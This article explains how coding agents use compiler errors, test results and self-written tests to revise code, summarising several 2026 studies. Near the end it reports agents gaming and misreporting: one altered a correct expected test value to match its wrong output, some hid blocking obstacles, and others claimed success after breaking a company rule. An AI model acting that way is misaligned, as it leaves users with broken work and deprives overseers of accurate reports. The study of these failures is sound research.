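A compiler error or failed test shows something that actually happened, whereas a user's diagnosis of a bug may be wrong. Coding agents therefore run their code as they work and use the results to revise it. This removes most of the errors that software can detect, but many omissions raise no error.

### The feedback loop

A simple version of the loop has four steps:

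1. The model writes a program from the request.
2. The harness compiles the program, runs it or tests it.
3. If something fails, the harness sends the model the error message.
4. The model revises the program, and the harness goes back to step 2.

The loop ends when no check fails or the model runs out of attempts.

The three-line version of `top_scores` doesn't ignore negative scores or reject a bad value of n. Python accepts the code and the programmer's only test passes, so the loop ends after one attempt with two requirements missing. If a second test used the scores 5 and −3, the harness would report that the function returned both numbers when the test expected only 5. That would give the model a reason to add a filter, but the feedback still wouldn't show that the check on n was missing.

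Suppose a share d of omissions makes some check fail, and the model repairs a share r of those. The share of omissions that remains is 1 − dr. If the checks detect 20% of omissions and the model repairs 90% of what they detect, 82% remain. A model that repaired every reported fault would still leave 80%. If the checks detected 80% of omissions, the first model would leave only 28%. Better checks therefore matter much more here than better repairs. (The formula ignores faults that revision introduces, which were common among the general models in *Feedback Over Form*.)

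### Compiler errors

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured the effect of compiler feedback alone. They had 16 models write C programs for 699 tasks from Rosetta Code, a public collection of programming problems and solutions. Each model first had one attempt per task. In a separate run, the gcc compiler checked each program, and the model could use the error messages to revise it, with up to five attempts in total.

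The compiler raised the share of programs that compiled by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. These five models include the smallest and largest gains:

| Model | Compiled, one attempt | Compiled, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.0% | 97.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.4% | 73.7% |
| Code Llama 7B (code-specialised) | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 99.9% |

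The small Qwen3-4B did better with feedback than any model did without it. Code Llama, the only code-specialised model, matched the general-purpose Mistral 7B without feedback and gained slightly more from it.

It is harder to tell whether the programs did more of what the tasks required. For most models, feedback barely changed the programs' measured similarity to the published solutions, in wording or in meaning. But similarity is a poor measure of correctness. Qwen3-4B's programs shared few words with the published solutions, yet all three that the researchers checked by hand were correct.

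That manual check covered three tasks for each of the 16 models. Adding up the results gives:

| | One attempt | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 14 |

"Partly correct" means that the program was a clear attempt at the task but lacked crucial components. With feedback, 12 fewer programs were incorrect, four more were correct, and eight more were partly correct. In this small sample, compiler feedback mostly helped models produce incomplete programs instead of failed ones. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, because the two columns come from separate attempts. For example, Llama 3.3 solved the easiest task without feedback but only partly solved it with feedback.

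Kjellberg and colleagues also sorted the errors on the tasks where the compiler helped most. Syntax errors fell by about 75%, and undefined references, in which a program relies on a function that doesn't exist, fell by 87%. About two-thirds of the undefined references came from programs with no `main` function, the starting point that a C program needs. Compiler feedback can therefore repair an omission if the language requires the missing part, but not if only the task requires it, as when a function is supposed to ignore negative scores.

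### Simulations that run but give the wrong results

In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code that turns a description of a system of pumps, pipes and tanks into a working simulation. The code had to work with either WNTR, a Python library for water networks, or Modelica, a language that describes systems through equations.

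Two models, the general-purpose Kimi K2.5 and the code-specialised Qwen3-Coder-Next, also did the task as agents. In one version of the experiment, the agent had to keep revising its code until it passed a validation check that tested only whether the code ran.

The researchers then compared the simulations with correct ones. For each component, they took the average error in quantities such as pressure and flow, and divided it by the range of the correct values. A component counted as correct if the result was at most 5%. The table gives the average results of three runs, without and with the validation check:

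| Tool and model | Functions that ran | Components simulated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Modelica, Kimi K2.5 | 69.2% → 92.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Modelica, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 25.6% → 84.6% | 0% → 0% |
| WNTR, Kimi K2.5 | 88.9% → 94.4% | 13.1% → 37.5% |
| WNTR, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 88.9% → 94.4% | 1.5% → 6.3% |

In Modelica, the validation check more than tripled the share of the code model's functions that ran, but neither model simulated any component correctly. The WNTR results improved, though Kimi's varied so much between runs that the size of its gain is very uncertain. Kimi has more than ten times as many parameters as Qwen3-Coder-Next, so its higher scores don't show an effect of specialisation.

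Stürmer and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to problems such as incorrect unit conversions and choosing the wrong component. A simulation can still run with a pipe of the wrong diameter. Vague requests also contributed to the errors. A request might call a component just a valve, although Modelica's standard library has several kinds, and running the code again wouldn't reveal which one the engineer meant.

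### Preventing errors in form

Software can also prevent some errors while the model is writing. In grammar-constrained generation, a parser tracks the unfinished program and works out which tokens could come next in a valid one. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest:

P′(t) = P(t)v(t) / Σ P(u)v(u)

Here P(t) is the model's original probability for token t, and v(t) is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is over all possible tokens u. Suppose the model has written `sorted(scores` and gives a closing round bracket a probability of 0.6, a comma 0.3 and a closing square bracket 0.1. The square bracket can't close a round one, so the software rules it out. The other two probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33.

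Type-constrained generation also checks declared types. Since `top_scores` must return a list of whole numbers, the software would block `return n`, which returns a single number. But it would allow `return []`, because an empty list is a valid list of whole numbers. A stub can therefore satisfy both kinds of constraint. The code may also end partway through if the model reaches its length limit.

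A grammar prevents only some compile errors, because a grammatical program can still have missing imports or incompatible types. Syntax errors made up about a third of the errors that Kjellberg and colleagues classified. In the C++ programs that Nogueira and colleagues collected, missing imports and incompatible types accounted for more than three-quarters of the compile errors from both the general and the code-specialised Qwen model.

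### Feedback on wrong answers

Feedback can help a model fix what a program means if it includes the correct results. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DatalogBench*, tested this with 136 tasks in Datalog, a language whose programs are rules for deriving new facts from known ones. For example, given a list of direct roads between towns, these two rules find every pair of towns connected by some route:

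```prolog
route(Start, End) :- road(Start, End).
route(Start, End) :- route(Start, Middle), road(Middle, End).
```

The first rule covers direct roads, and the second adds longer routes. If a model leaves out the second rule, the program still compiles and runs, but given roads from A to B and from B to C, it never finds the route from A to C. The compiler would not report an error, but comparing the program's output with the correct output would reveal the missing pair.

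Two coding agents received comparisons of this kind: OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5. They had up to four turns per task. After each turn, the harness ran the program on one example and returned either the compile error or a sample of the facts that differed from the correct output. The researchers scored the final programs on other inputs, which the agents hadn't seen. These are averages over three runs, compared with the same models answering once without feedback:

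| | GPT-5.6 Sol | With Codex | Claude Opus 5 | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 53.2% | 83.1% | 64.2% | 86.8% |
| Failed to compile, of 136 | 35.0 | 0.3 | 19.7 | 0.3 |
| Compiled but not exactly right, of 136 | 28.7 | 22.7 | 29.0 | 17.0 |

Compile failures almost disappeared, but the number of programs that gave wrong answers fell by only 21% for Codex and 41% for Claude Code. The agents probably fixed more wrong answers than these figures suggest, because some programs that used to fail to compile may now compile and give a wrong answer.

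Datalog programs often need intermediate relations, and models frequently used one without declaring it. In another comparison, the researchers added the missing declarations to the one-attempt programs without changing any rules. This alone solved 9 of the 41 tasks that Codex gained in an average run, and none of the 32 that Claude Code gained. The remaining gains required other changes to the programs, some of which may only have corrected syntax. The agents could also use files and a command line, so the error reports may not explain the whole improvement.

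Of the programs that matched the example, about 13% from Codex and 11% from Claude Code failed on the unseen inputs. A program without the second road rule would have matched the example if it contained only direct roads. Most of the remaining errors were in tasks that needed recursion, in which a rule uses its own results, as the second road rule does.

### Tests that agents write themselves

Often nobody knows the correct results in advance, so an agent has to write its own tests. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune studied this in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), using finite element analysis, which engineers use to estimate how a structure bends or moves by dividing it into small pieces. They set 17 programming tasks for six general-purpose models and gave each model five trials at each task. In SimpleAgent, a harness built for the study, a model could run its code and tests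 and see the output, but not the reference answers.

This feedback often helped. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 32.9% of its trials when it answered once and 65.9% as an agent. The researchers also estimated how often a model would succeed three times in a row, by taking every group of three from its five trials on each task and counting the groups with no failures. A model that succeeds in four of the five trials gets 40%, because four of the ten groups contain no failure. On this measure, Claude Opus 5 rose from 65.9% to 77.1%, but GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed, from 38.8% to 38.2%.

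The researchers then examined 249 incorrect programs that agents had submitted in SimpleAgent or OpenHands. Language models judged why the agents' own checks had missed the errors, and could give more than one reason for each program:

| Weakness in the checks | Share of programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests missed relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
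| Checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 treated properties such as symmetry as proof that its method was correct |
| Code and tests shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property in both |
| Agent explained away or changed a test result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the code after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted an untested revision that introduced an error |
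| Tests tolerated large errors | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna's test would have accepted zero as the answer |

These percentages are rough, since the three judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 programs and a fourth model decided the rest. The analysis also left out successful programs, so it can't show how often agents with weak tests happened to get the right answer.

Shared errors are a particular problem for completeness. If a model overlooks the requirement that n must be at least 1, it probably won't test `top_scores` with n = 0 either. It may write dozens of tests that all pass without exposing the omission.

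Writing good code and writing good tests also turned out to be different skills. Among 15 models that answered once, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% for programs and 82.6% for tests.

Hamdi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the code and Claude Fable 5.1 test it without seeing the source. The tester worked from the original task description, kept its tests for later versions and decided when to submit. Of the 85 submissions, 79 were correct. The estimated chance of three successes in a row was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each answered once. Reversing the roles gave an estimate of 84.7%.

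In one trial with the roles reversed, Fable's first program matched a known solution almost perfectly. Astra then tested other loads and shapes and exposed two errors, which Fable fixed. The experiment doesn't show how much of the overall gain came from having a separate tester, because the researchers didn't test either model working alone with the same amount of computation. Still, a tester that starts from the request may notice a requirement that the coder overlooked.

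### Unfinished work that passes its checks

Even a good test suite usually checks only what the code does. Maintainers may also expect documentation, new tests and code that follows the project's conventions. An agent can get the main functionality right and leave some of that work out. Reinforcement learning on tests doesn't reward that work unless the tests check for it.

People can judge work against a fuller list of requirements. The research group Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when judged by the standards for human work.

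Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the group's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results. This shows that models can score well on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer wants. The results don't measure omissions from code, because many of the tasks weren't programming and a model can fall short through poor work as well as missing work.

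An incomplete result does less harm if the model admits that something is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model fails to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that stopped it from doing part of a job. OpenAI tests its models for this. The agents that Ivanov and colleagues tested almost always reported success, even when they had broken a company rule. If an agent hides an obstacle, the user may receive code that runs and a report that makes the job sound finished, with no hint that part of the work is missing.

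Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the two models that Ivanov and colleagues tested are all general-purpose, so general-purpose models can also leave work unfinished and fail to report it. Code-specialised models could still have these problems more often.
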